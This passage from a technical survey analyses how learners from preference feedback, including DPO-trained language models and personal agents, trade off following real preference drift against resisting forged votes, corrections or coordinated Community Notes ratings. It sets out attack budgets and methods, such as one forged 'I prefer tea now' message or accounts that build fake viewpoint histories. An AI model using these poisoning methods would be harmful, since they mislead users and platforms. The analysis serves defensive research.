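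A short memory reduces the *response time*, the number of new labels a learner needs before it changes its choice after a real change in preferences. In the earlier example, 9,000 old votes, 90% of them for A, are followed by 1,000 new votes, only 10% of them for A. An ordinary fit estimates 82% support for A. With 100 votes per step and $\gamma=0.95$, the discounted estimate is 58%. The discounted estimate falls below half after a total of about 1,400 new votes, while the ordinary fit needs 9,000. Discounting also gives the newest 1% of labels about 5% of the weight, whether they are honest or forged.

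The best memory length depends on how much preferences change. For a model with $d$ features, Son and colleagues set

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{V}{dT}},$$

where $V$ limits how far the model's ideal parameters may move, and they assume that $V$ is known. The regret of the trained model is then at most of order $d\sqrt V\,n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ labels. Standard methods for fixed preferences achieve $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels under drift, compared with four times as many without it.

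Discounting is also common in bandit research. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) lists a discounting method for preferences that stay constant between abrupt changes. The method's regret bound grows with the cube root of the number of changes and with $T^{2/3}$, which is faster in $T$ than Saha and Gupta's bound for switches. The method is also not guaranteed to run in reasonable time.

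In an artificial test with eight features, preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, moved steadily for 33 more, and then stopped changing. The formula gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94, but NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of new choices correctly for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. The range may be this wide partly because preferences were stable in the final third. Even a $\gamma$ of 0.97 means a memory of 33 steps, so most of the weight falls on labels from after the change.

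Son and colleagues also trained Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on three kinds of artificial drift:

- **From one country to another.** The labels moved gradually from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final choices, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt didn't help ordinary DPO much.
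- **From one automatic judge to another.** The labels came from one reward model until step 51, 66 or 81 and from another afterwards. NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 points when the change was late and the judges disagreed on most labels. When they disagreed on 70% or fewer, the two methods did about equally well.
- **From helpfulness to safety.** The labels first favoured helpful answers and later safe ones. With a gradual change, NS-DPO was more than ten points better.

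In a test without any drift, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO, so the shorter memory reduced accuracy little there. But for the sudden changes from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues used the known date of the change to set $\gamma$. For a change at step 81, their rule gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.76, a memory of roughly four steps. Someone training a real system would not know the date, and none of the experiments involved people who changed their minds.

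### Learning from one user's corrections

A single vote carries little information, but a personal assistant can sometimes learn a new preference from one sentence. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) study agents that keep written notes about each user. The agent may ask a question before it acts, and the user may correct it afterwards, for example by saying that they now prefer Sprite to Coke.

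They compare agents that use such corrections with agents that ignore them. Suppose a user's preferences switch at most $S$ times in $T$ rounds, and the agent's notes always seem to settle what it should do. An agent that updates its notes after the first error following each switch makes at most $S$ mistakes, while one that ignores corrections makes a number proportional to $T$ in the worst case.

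The proof of the second part uses a single switch at a random time. The user makes the same requests before and after the switch, so an agent that ignores corrections cannot tell that anything has changed. Its best plan is to serve the old drink for the first half of the run and the new one for the second half, and it still makes about $T/4$ mistakes on average. Over 100 rounds, that is about 25 mistakes, compared with one for the agent that uses corrections.

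Liang and colleagues tested this in household tasks and online shopping. Language models played the users, and in shopping a fixed set of rules judged the purchases. The agents first learned each user's preferences. Then the preferences changed, and the agents had another chance to learn before a final test without feedback.

| Agent | Success after the change, household tasks | Success after the change, shopping |
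|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Only asks before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Only accepts corrections | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory. Once it had a note about a preference, it did not ask again and kept acting on the note after it was outdated. Even the best agent failed in about 30% of cases, so the updates were less reliable than in the proposition. Some preferences depended on the situation, such as whether the user was tired, so one correction may not reveal the whole pattern.

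The limit of $S$ mistakes depends on the strong assumption that whenever the agent makes a mistake, the user's correction contains enough information to identify the right action. The proof also assumes that no correction is false. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

One forged correction is then enough to change what the agent does. Suppose the agent has always served a user coffee, and a message from the user's account says, "I prefer tea now." If the user really has switched, the agent must serve tea next time, or it will make a second mistake after a single switch. If someone else sent the message and the user still wants coffee, the agent has the same record, so it will also serve tea. It will keep serving tea until the user corrects it, and the forger can then send the message again. If the agent instead waits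 for two matching corrections, a forger needs two messages to mislead it, but the agent also makes two mistakes after every real switch.

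## One learner that must follow change and resist attack

An agent that waits for a second correction is harder to fool but slower to notice a real change. Every learner faces this tradeoff, however well it analyses its feedback, and a short argument gives a lower bound on the resulting loss.

### Two worlds with identical votes

Suppose 60% of users prefer A until some round $\tau$. In World 1, only 40% prefer A from the next round on. In World 2, 60% still prefer A, but an attacker replaces the next $C$ votes with random votes, 40% of them for A. The assistant incurs a loss $\Delta$ in each round it gives the wrong answer. Here $\Delta$ is 0.2, because the wrong answer disappoints 60% of users and the right one disappoints 40%.

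During those $C$ rounds the votes have the same distribution in both worlds. Any learner therefore gives answer A equally often on average in both, even if it chooses partly at random. Call this average number $N$. Giving A is wrong in World 1 and giving B is wrong in World 2, so

$$\text{loss}_1\ge N\Delta,\qquad \text{loss}_2\ge (C-N)\Delta,\qquad \max(\text{loss}_1,\text{loss}_2)\ge\frac{C\Delta}{2}.$$

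If the attacker can forge 500 votes, the learner disappoints at least 50 extra users in one of the two worlds.

The argument needs these assumptions:

- The learner sees only the votes, with no provenance and no trusted sample.
- Both worlds are possible. A guarantee that opinion never switches, or that nobody can forge $C$ votes, would rule one of them out.
- The attacker knows what votes would look like after a real switch and can replace every vote for a while. If the learner chooses which answers users compare, the attacker can supply a suitable vote for any pair.
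- A wrong answer costs the same in both worlds, and the run lasts at least $C$ rounds after $\tau$.
- The loss depends on what genuine users want at each moment, as in dynamic regret.

The learner may be given everything else, including $\tau$, $C$ and both percentages. A long honest history doesn't help, because the history is the same in both worlds. If preferences could never change, a million honest votes for A would justify ignoring 500 conflicting ones.

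The attacker in World 2 also forges more votes than it needs to. Replacing a random third of the votes with votes for B is enough to lower A's share from 60% to 40%, so $C$ forged votes last $3C$ rounds and the bound triples. An attacker who sees each vote before deciding whether to change it can get the same result by flipping a third of the votes for A, which is a fifth of all votes. The attack then lasts $5C$ rounds on average, and 500 flips cause a loss of at least 250 in one of the worlds.

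The same comparison limits how many forged votes an attacker needs to change the learner's choice. If a learner switches to B within $R$ votes of a real change, an attacker can make it switch with at most $R$ forged votes by imitating that change. Therefore, if 500 forged votes can never make a learner switch, it needs more than 500 votes to respond to a real change.

### A window of 1,000 votes

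The response time is only an upper limit on how much false feedback an attacker needs, and the best attack often requires much less. Suppose the assistant keeps the latest 1,000 votes and gives whichever answer has the majority. At first, 600 of those votes are for A. Each new vote replaces the oldest one, which was for A 60% of the time.

After A's real support switches to 40%, each new vote lowers A's count by 0.2 on average, so A loses its majority after 500 new votes. An attacker who votes only for B lowers the count by 0.6 per vote on average and needs about 167 votes. Honest votes that arrive during the attack don't help A much, since on average they replace old votes with the same mix.

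A longer window raises both numbers in proportion. With a window of 10,000 votes, the assistant responds to the real switch after 5,000, and the attacker needs 1,667.

The assistant could also screen for unusual unanimity by discarding any long run of votes in which clearly more than 60% are for B. An attacker who writes the whole run then has to include votes for A, so each forged vote moves the window only as far as a genuine one would. This raises the number of forged votes needed to 500. No screen can raise it further without also rejecting the real switch, because the attacker's votes now look exactly like it.

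On a busy service, however, the attacker needs to forge only part of the run. If two honest votes arrive for every forged vote for B, the mixture contains exactly 40% for A and passes the screen. The window flips after 500 votes, only 167 of them forged. To force the attacker to cast more votes, the screen would have to examine the forged votes separately, for instance by grouping votes by source.

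The screen also depends on how far genuine opinion can move. If it has to let through a fall in A's share to 20%, an attacker who writes everything can imitate that fall with only 250 votes.

### Budgets that run out and budgets that renew

How much a longer window helps depends on the attacker's limits. If 60% of genuine votes support A, forged votes for B must fill a sixth of the window to remove A's majority. An attacker with a total of $C$ forged votes can't fill that much of a window longer than $6C$. But the assistant then needs more than $3C$ votes to follow the real switch, and it loses at least $0.6C$ each time opinion switches.

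Shortening the window does not increase the maximum damage from a given number of forged votes. A forged vote stays in a window of $W$ votes for $W$ rounds, and the attacker needs $W/6$ forged votes in the window at once to cause a wrong answer. So $C$ forged votes can cause at most $6C$ wrong answers, for a total loss of at most $1.2C$.

Suppose the attacker has 1,000 votes. The attack has no effect on a learner with a window just over 6,000, but that learner loses 600 after each real switch in opinion. With a window of 400, the learner loses only 40 after each switch and at most 1,200 to the attack over the whole run. If opinion switches three or more times, the learner loses less in total with the short window, even though the attacker can fool it. Complete immunity is the better choice only when real change is rare or when being fooled even briefly does unusual harm.

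With a finite budget, the attacker also eventually runs out of votes. An attacker who mixes forged and honest votes can imitate the switch for $3C$ rounds, so a new majority that lasts much longer than that is probably real. (Against an attacker who can choose which votes to flip, the learner has to wait for $5C$.)

If the attacker's budget renews, waiting may not help the learner tell the two worlds apart. Apart from sampling error, a contamination fraction below a sixth never removes A's majority from a window of any length, but a fraction above a sixth can remove it permanently. An attacker who controls a third of the votes can make World 2 look like World 1 indefinitely, and the learner then loses at least 0.1 a round on average in one of them. If an attacker may also be present in World 1, where they would vote for A to hide the switch, a sixth is enough, because the votes then split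 50–50 in both worlds.

A renewing attack does only limited harm, though, when the genuine majority is large enough. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, studied fixed preferences with a constant share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted feedback. Their motivating case is a beekeeper who compares treatments by counting dead mites by hand and sometimes miscounts. If two options differ by $\Delta$ and honest feedback has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference a learner can use shrinks to

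$$\Delta(1-\varepsilon)-2\varepsilon\sigma .$$

As long as the usable difference stays positive, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For an answer that pleases 60% of users and one that pleases 40%, $\sigma$ is 0.49 and the usable difference reaches zero at about 17%, close to the one-sixth given above.

Kapoor and colleagues use a limit that lies between the two kinds of budget. As Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021) describe it in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, at most a share $\eta$ of all rounds up to any moment may be corrupted. If $\eta$ is 1%, an attacker who forges none of the first million votes can therefore forge about the next 10,000 in a row. To resist this, the window would have to cover the last 60,000 votes, and the assistant would need 30,000 votes to follow a real switch. Both numbers grow with the total number of votes, so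 an older system has to follow real switches more slowly.

### Counting forgery as drift, or drift as forgery

A learner can handle both problems by treating forged feedback as another kind of change. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that methods for changing environments then apply directly to corruption, but with weaker guarantees. A learner designed for total variation $V$ has a regret bound of order $\sqrt T+V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If we replace $V$ with the amount of corruption $C$, the bound is about 100,000 for a million rounds and $C=1{,}000$, compared with about 2,000 for methods designed for corruption.

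A learner can also treat drift as corruption. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) measures changes in the environment as an amount of corruption $C$ and proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt T+C$. When $C$ is unknown, its algorithm runs several copies of the learner, each set for a different amount of corruption.

The table compares the two ways of counting over a million rounds. Each event moves the votes by 20 points while it lasts, and the bounds leave out constants.

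| Event | Size as corruption | Size as variation | Corruption bound | Drift bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion switches for good halfway through | 100,000 | 0.2 | 101,000 | 6,800 |
| One attack of 1,000 rounds | 200 | 0.4 | 1,200 | 8,400 |
| 100 attacks of ten rounds each | 200 | 40 | 1,200 | 35,000 |

Counted as corruption, a permanent switch keeps using up the budget. Counted as variation, a long attack looks small and many short ones look large. (The drift bounds also treat forged votes as real preferences. Measured by what users really wanted, the regret could be up to 400 higher in the last two rows.)

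A learner's guarantee is therefore poor if it counts a permanent change in preferences as corruption, or frequent forgery as drift. The best choice depends on whether preferences changed or votes were forged, and the votes alone may not be enough to tell.

### Learners for moving preferences and forged feedback

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) analyses changing rewards and corrupted feedback together. In its model, each answer has $d$ features, and its true reward can change arbitrarily every round. After seeing which answer the learner chose, an adversary can alter the reward that the learner sees, within a total budget $C$.

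The standard approach for arbitrarily changing rewards is to choose answers at random and give more weight to rewards from rarely chosen ones. If the learner chooses an answer in 1% of rounds, it multiplies each reward from that answer by 100 to make up for the missing observations. If an attacker waits for those rounds, the learner multiplies the forged rewards by 100 too, so ten of them count as much as 1,000 ordinary ones. An attacker who must commit before the learner chooses would waste most of the effort on rounds in which the learner chooses a different answer.

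Di and Gu replace the multiplication with a different estimate. It limits the influence of each observation by a quantity that the algorithm calculates for each answer, called a radius, which never shrinks. The regret is then of order

$$d\sqrt T+dC,$$

apart from logarithms. The best earlier bound for this problem had $\sqrt{d^3T}$ as its first term. With ten features and a million rounds, that term falls from about 32,000 to 10,000. For a continuous range of answers, the method has to divide the range into a number of options that grows exponentially with $d$, so it is impractical when there are many features.

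The learner must know $C$ and the length of the run. More importantly, its regret is measured against the best *fixed* answer, so it can meet the guarantee without following a change in preferences. If support for A falls from 60% to 40% halfway through a million rounds, always giving A meets the guarantee but loses 100,000 compared with switching answers at that point.

Guarantees for dynamic regret need some limit on change, as *Bandits in Flux* (2026) also notes, but some learners don't have to know the limit in advance. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) converts a learner for nearly constant conditions into one that handles changing conditions and doesn't need to know how much they will change. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) doesn't need to know either the amount of change or the noise level in advance, and it tolerates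 noise with occasional extreme values. But even extreme noise differs from forged feedback if it averages out around the truth, because an attacker chooses which way forged feedback pushes the learner.

Drift is much easier to separate from corruption when the learner knows how the feedback is corrupted. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) covers feedback distorted by a known rule, as when users randomise their answers for privacy. If each vote has a 10% chance of being flipped, true support $p$ appears as $0.1+0.8p$. A fall in support from 60% to 40% then appears as a fall from 58% to 42%, and the learner can work backwards from the recorded rate to the true one. The rule may change over time, but the learner must always know the current one, which an attacker would not reveal.

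Knowing the form of the drift can help too. In *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024), rewards change because a hidden quantity follows a simple recurrence. The learner can then treat the problem as one with fixed rewards and partly corrupted background information. Opinion seldom follows such a recurrence, and an attacker who knew the recurrence could forge votes that fit it.

Regret also increases when $C$ is unknown. When $C$ is known, Zhao, Zhou and Gu widen their learner's margin of uncertainty to account for it, and the regret is proportional to $C\sqrt T$. When $C$ is unknown, their learner runs versions with different margins, much like Lykouris and colleagues' side-by-side learners, and chooses among them at random. The regret then grows with $C^2\sqrt T$, so the guarantee is useful only if $C$ stays well below $T^{1/4}$, which is about 32 over a million rounds. Di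 and colleagues' method for dueling bandits avoids the $C^2$ factor by using a fixed tolerance for corruption, but it gives no guarantee once the attacker exceeds that tolerance.

### Best of both worlds

The two worlds in *best of both worlds* are rewards drawn from a fixed distribution and rewards that may change arbitrarily, not genuine drift and manipulation. In the first, good learners have regret of order $\log T$. In the second, the best possible regret against a fixed option is of order $\sqrt T$. A best-of-both-worlds learner achieves both rates without knowing which world it is in.

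Early versions tested whether the rewards looked random and switched method if they didn't. Newer ones use a single rule that balances past results against a penalty for committing too strongly to one option. This rule also works between the two extremes, when an adversary changes a limited amount of otherwise random feedback. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds*, prove that if the regret without corruption is at most $\mathcal R$, the regret with corruption is of order

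$$\mathcal R+\sqrt{C\mathcal R},$$

and the learner doesn't need to know $C$. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, had already shown that a square root is the best possible dependence on $C$ in a closely related setting.

This seems much better than a loss proportional to $C$. Over a million rounds with two options that differ by 0.2, $\mathcal R$ is about 70, and a corruption of 1,000 adds only about 260. The increase is this small because Ito and colleagues measure regret on the rewards *after* corruption. If forged votes make B look better for 1,000 rounds, choosing B in those rounds counts as correct.

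That is a sensible measure if the rewards really changed, as they did for Lykouris and colleagues' restaurant beside the construction work. If someone forged the reviews, the restaurant was as good as ever, so only the original rewards should count. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) uses this second measure, in which corruption changes the losses the learner observes but not the losses it incurs. Changing from one measure to the other can add up to $2C$ to the regret, which brings back the loss proportional to $C$. Choosing a measure requires deciding whether a change was drift or manipulation, which the learner can't do.

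Like Di and Gu's guarantee, a best-of-both-worlds guarantee compares the learner with one fixed option, so it does not require the learner to follow a switch. Ito and colleagues can adapt theirs to give lower regret when rewards change little from round to round, but the benchmark is still fixed. Individual yes-or-no votes also jump back and forth from round to round, even when opinion is steady.

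Even with the favourable measure, the square root has a limit. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, consider answers whose rewards depend on shared features, so that trying one answer can give information about others. They construct problems in which gathering this information is cheap, but the best answer is ahead by only a small amount $\Delta_{\min}$. For large enough $C$ and $T$, some attack then causes every learner a regret of order at least

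$$\min\Big\{\sqrt T,\ \sqrt{C/\Delta_{\min}}\Big\}.$$

With a corruption of 1,000 and a lead of 0.1, the second term is 100. If the lead is 0.001, the term rises to 1,000, which equals $\sqrt T$ for a million rounds. Good information doesn't protect a learner when the lead is small, because an attacker needs little corruption to erase it. Zhao and Tan's own method comes very close to this bound in its dependence on the lead.

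With infinitely many answers, even regret proportional to $\sqrt C$ can be impossible to achieve. Zhao and Tan show that if some answers are nearly as good as the best one but quite different from it, regret can be of order $C^{2/3}$ when $C$ is about $\sqrt T$. For a million rounds and a corruption of 1,000, $C^{2/3}$ is 100, while $\sqrt C$ is about 32.

| Method | What may happen to the feedback | What the learner must know | What its regret compares it with |
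|---|---|---|---|
| Di and Gu | True rewards move, and an attacker forges some feedback | $C$ and the length of the run | The best fixed answer |
| Ito and colleagues | Fixed random rewards with some corruption, or arbitrary rewards | Not $C$ | The best fixed option |
| *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* | Rewards move, and a known rule distorts them | The rule at every moment | The best option at each moment |
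| *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* | The target moves, and the noise has extreme values | Neither the amount of movement nor the noise level | A moving target |

None of these four methods combines a moving benchmark with protection against an unknown amount of forgery. Such a method may still be possible, because the two-world argument shows only that it would lose in proportion to $C$ in one of the worlds.

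### Testing noise and drift separately

Experiments can also miss the conflict. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) studied personal agents that learn which tools a user likes, such as a favourite app for ordering coffee. In the simulation, 50 users made 500 requests each across ten subjects, with six tools for each subject. The agents that did best relied on a simple statistical learner and called a language model mainly to check whether the user had named a particular tool.

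Gan and colleagues also list three harder conditions: flipping 20% of the feedback at random, withholding half of it, and changing the users' preferences abruptly at round 250. Random flips are very different from an attack because they leave the favourite tool in the lead. Its success rate falls from 100% to 80%, while the other tools' rate rises from zero to 20%. A learner with a long memory handles random flips well, but a short memory works better when preferences change abruptly.

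One of the simplest agents in the study picks the tool with the highest past success rate and doesn't experiment after trying each tool once. When a user with a single favourite changes preference, the agent has had about 20 successes with the old favourite, and about 25 requests on that subject remain. Even if the old favourite fails every time from then on, its success rate falls only to about 44%, while the new favourite's rate is usually still zero from its one early trial. The agent would resist almost any attack in those rounds, but it would also never adopt the new preference.

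Their theory allows for an imperfect statistical learner, provided it ends up less wrong than the language model alone. It counts both noise and drift as errors in the learner's estimate, without distinguishing them. A test of the trade-off between following change and resisting attack would use the same feedback in two sets of runs. From round 250, the feedback would favour a new tool, because the preference had changed in one set and someone was forging feedback in the other. Since the agent would see the same feedback in both sets, doing well in one would mean doing badly in the other for as long as the forgery lasted.

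### Delay, reversal and partial updates

A system's operators can still choose which kind of loss to accept. Waiting for confirmation, the most obvious choice, can give less protection against forged votes than a longer window with the same response time. Suppose the assistant with the 1,000-vote window finds a majority for B but also requires a majority in the next 500 votes before it switches. It now responds to a real change after 1,000 votes instead of 500. An attacker needs 167 forged votes to flip the window and 84 more to win the next batch, or about 250 in all. A plain 2,000-vote window would also respond after 1,000 votes, but the attacker would need 333 forged votes to flip it.

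Waiting is more useful if better information arrives in the meantime. *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations* (2024) gives a framework for feedback whose recorded value may change after the learner first sees it. The framework covers both delayed feedback, where the correct value arrives late, and corrupted feedback, where it never arrives and the delay is therefore infinite. One version allows negative entries, so that a later record can cancel part of an earlier one. If a fraud team identifies fake accounts after two weeks, the learner can treat their feedback as delayed by two weeks instead of permanently corrupted.

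To benefit from such corrections, a system must be able to reverse its updates. If an attacker casts 167 votes for B in a burst, they stay in the window while the next 833 honest votes arrive, and the assistant keeps giving the wrong answer, which causes a loss of about 167. If the operators identify and delete the forged votes after 200 honest ones, the loss stops at 40, though the deletion can't recover that amount. To do this, the operators need to have stored the individual votes, and if the system trains a model on its feedback, they also need a copy of the earlier model. Keeping the deleted votes is also wise, in case they turn out to be genuine.

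In a partial update, the assistant gives B to a share $x$ of users and A to the rest. Let $\Delta_1$ be the loss from giving A after a real switch, and $\Delta_2$ the loss from giving B during an attack. The average loss per round is $(1-x)\Delta_1$ in World 1 and $x\Delta_2$ in World 2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$x=\frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}.$$

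If both losses are 0.2, the assistant should give B to half the users. It then loses 0.1 a round in either world, which matches the $\Delta/2$ of the lower bound. If wrongly giving B does nine times as much harm as wrongly giving A, only 10% of users should get B. The loss is then 0.18 a round in either world, only slightly less than the 0.2 the assistant would risk by keeping A for everyone.

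## Community Notes: requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree

The social network X (formerly Twitter) runs a fact-checking programme called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X shows a note to the public only if its ratings pass a test. Since volunteers choose which notes to rate, anyone who wants to get a note shown or hidden can send supporters to rate it.

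X first used a simple majority rule for Community Notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that X switched on 28 February 2022 to *bridging*, which favours notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Under bridging, two hundred forged votes have little effect unless they seem to come from people who usually disagree with each other. The method therefore depends on attackers being unable to pass easily as members of several camps.

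### How X scores a note

X records a Helpful rating as 1, a Somewhat Helpful one as 0.5 and a Not Helpful one as 0. It then approximates the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ by

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n .$$

This technique, *matrix factorisation*, comes from systems that recommend films. Each term accounts for a different reason why someone might rate a note highly:

- The overall mean $\mu$ covers the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
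- The rater intercept $i_u$ covers this rater's generosity.
- The product of the rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$ covers shared viewpoint. It is positive when both factors have the same sign and negative when they differ.
- The note intercept $i_n$ covers the support that generosity and viewpoint leave unexplained.

A high note intercept thus means that people on both sides like the note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), four of whose authors work on Community Notes, gives 0.40 as the usual threshold for display. Only about 8% of the 1.85 million notes in its data had Helpful status.

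X estimates these numbers together, from the ratings alone, by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports a penalty weight of 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. Explaining support by viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by the note's quality.

With the raters' parameters held fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. Each rater is a point, with the rater's factor on the horizontal axis and the rating, minus $\mu$ and $i_u$, on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height where the rater factor is zero is the note intercept.

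Suppose everyone who has rated a note has a factor of 0.5 and rated it Helpful. If $\mu$ and $i_u$ are both 0.17, the values Selvam and colleagues use, each adjusted rating is 0.66. The ratings all fall on the same point, so many lines fit them equally well, and the penalties lead to one with an intercept of at most 0.29. That is too low for the note to be shown, however many people from that camp support it.

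### Easier to block than to promote

Suppose two camps rate the note, camp 1 with a factor of 0.5 and camp 2 with a factor of −0.5. Without the penalties, the line passes through each camp's average rating, so the intercept is the midpoint of the two averages, minus 0.34. The table shows a surge of support for one note and a small attack on another.

| Note | Helpful in camp 1 | Helpful in camp 2 | Helpful overall | Note factor | Note intercept |
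|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 58% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| After 200 more Helpful ratings from camp 1 | 219 of 220 | 4 of 20 | 93% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Second note | 162 of 180 | 16 of 20 | 89% | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| After ten Not Helpful ratings from camp 2 | 162 of 180 | 16 of 30 | 85% | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The surge would have easily won the note a majority vote, but it moves the intercept by only 0.02. Camp 1 already liked the note, and extra votes can't lift that camp's average above 100%. The factor rises about twice as much, since the gap between the camps has widened.

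The ten hostile ratings barely change the overall share, but they push the second note below the threshold. They make up only 5% of all its ratings but a third of those from camp 2. A limit on the forged share of all feedback therefore gives less protection here than in a plain vote, because a forger can concentrate forged ratings in the camp with fewer raters.

In this simplified version, a note is displayed only if the percentages of each camp rating it Helpful average more than 74%. If everyone in camp 1 rates it Helpful, more than 48% of camp 2 must do so too. One camp can't get a note displayed on its own, but it can prevent or end a note's display.

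### Accounts that imitate several viewpoints

X infers each rater's factor from past ratings, which an attacker can also supply. Selvam and colleagues show in simulations that coordinated accounts can build rating histories that make them appear to hold different viewpoints. When these accounts later agree on a note, the model counts their agreement as support from raters with different viewpoints. The simulations used X's public data and code, not the live platform.

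To measure how much this matters, the researchers estimated how many added ratings would lift each note above 0.40. They left out notes more than two weeks old, because X locks their status. The table gives the share of notes that would need fewer than ten added ratings.

| Starting intercept | Accounts limited to viewpoints reached in the simulation | Accounts with any real rater's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
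| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's figure of "up to 10.7%" thus refers to the lower half of notes and to the wider range of viewpoints. It covers only the matrix factorisation, without X's other safeguards. It also assumes that nobody else responds, but a bad note that reaches the public would attract new ratings and might soon lose its status. However, the method for choosing ratings was not always optimal, so some notes may need fewer ratings than it found.

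The analysis also found that a Not Helpful rating can sometimes *raise* a note's score. Suppose that everyone who has rated a note has a factor near −0.5 and likes it. Someone at −1, further out on the same side, then rates it Not Helpful. This pulls the outer end of the fitted line down, which makes the line steeper and therefore higher at zero. The model now predicts more support from people in the middle, though none of them has rated the note. This can happen only when the existing raters are close together and the new one is more extreme. Selvam and colleagues call it "arguably an undesirable property".

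They estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

$$C=c_m+n_v n_a c_a+n_v c_v ,$$

where $c_m$ is the cost of modelling how X will score notes, $n_v$ the number of ratings needed, $n_a$ the number of accounts needed per rating, $c_a$ the cost of an account and $c_v$ the cost of casting a rating. With ten ratings, one account for each, $3 a month for a phone number and five cents of labour per rating, the total is $30.50. (This leaves out the work of building the rating histories. The simulated accounts rated 100 notes each, which at five cents a rating would add $50.) An attacker can reuse the accounts, although that makes them easier to detect.

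Accounts are an attacker's largest expense, so the most effective defence is to increase the number an attacker needs. If X scored a note from a random 1% of raters, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample. X has deployed a version of this idea. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings it solicited from contributors, and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the ordinary one.

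X already had several other safeguards:

- It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and can drop their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.
- It requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, though accounts that imitate both sides meet this requirement anyway.

The new filter depends on how a rating reached X, a form of provenance, rather than on the rater's apparent viewpoint. Attackers can't control which of their accounts X asks for ratings, even though they decide how those accounts rate. As described, though, the filter can only stop a note from being displayed, so it doesn't protect a good note that attackers have rated down. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of ratings could also push many displayed notes below the threshold.

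The requirement for diverse raters can fail even without imitation. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X uses a single viewpoint scale "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add dimensions as the data grow. On one scale, any group with members at both ends looks diverse. If a singer's fans on the left and right all rate down a note about the singer, the model records opposition from both camps. A second dimension could separate fans from other raters, but Selvam and colleagues warn that extra dimensions may pick up differences in humour or writing style instead. The system would then require agreement across divisions that don't matter.

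### Large numbers of hostile raters

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings because the true quality of real notes is unknown. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Every note had a known intercept and factor, and counted as helpful if its intercept was above 0.4 and its factor was between −0.5 and 0.5.

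Some raters were coordinated attackers who rated helpful notes from the side they wanted to suppress as if those notes were unhelpful, and rated everything else honestly. The attack began to suppress targeted notes when about 5% of raters took part. At about 20%, X's algorithm published none of the helpful notes from the targeted side, while the other side's notes were unaffected. The share of all notes from the targeted side that were published fell from around 20% to around 1%.

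When Truong and colleagues made honest raters more polarised, or more inclined to rate notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted. In the conditions most favourable to the system, it took 19%.

Truong and colleagues assigned the attacker role at random, so the attackers came from across the range of viewpoints without having to imitate anyone, an advantage that bridging is supposed to deny them. The simulation therefore shows how much damage a diverse group can do, but not how easily an attacker could assemble one. Five per cent of raters is also a large group on the real platform, about 58,000 of the 1.15 million in the June 2025 dataset. Attacking a single note takes far fewer people, because the average note in that dataset has 71 ratings, and 18 more would make up a fifth of the new total.

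X also has a filter that removes raters unless at least two thirds of their ratings match the final status of the notes. In a separate test, attackers rated down all helpful notes, whatever their side. The filter worked well until the attackers made up about 12% of raters. Beyond that point, they changed so many outcomes that their ratings matched the final statuses, so the filter stopped removing them.

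Even with only honest raters, the algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in most conditions. In a smaller test, where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3% of them. Missing ratings in realistic data seem to cause much of the problem. Since helpful notes often go unpublished without an attack, a missing note is weak evidence of one.

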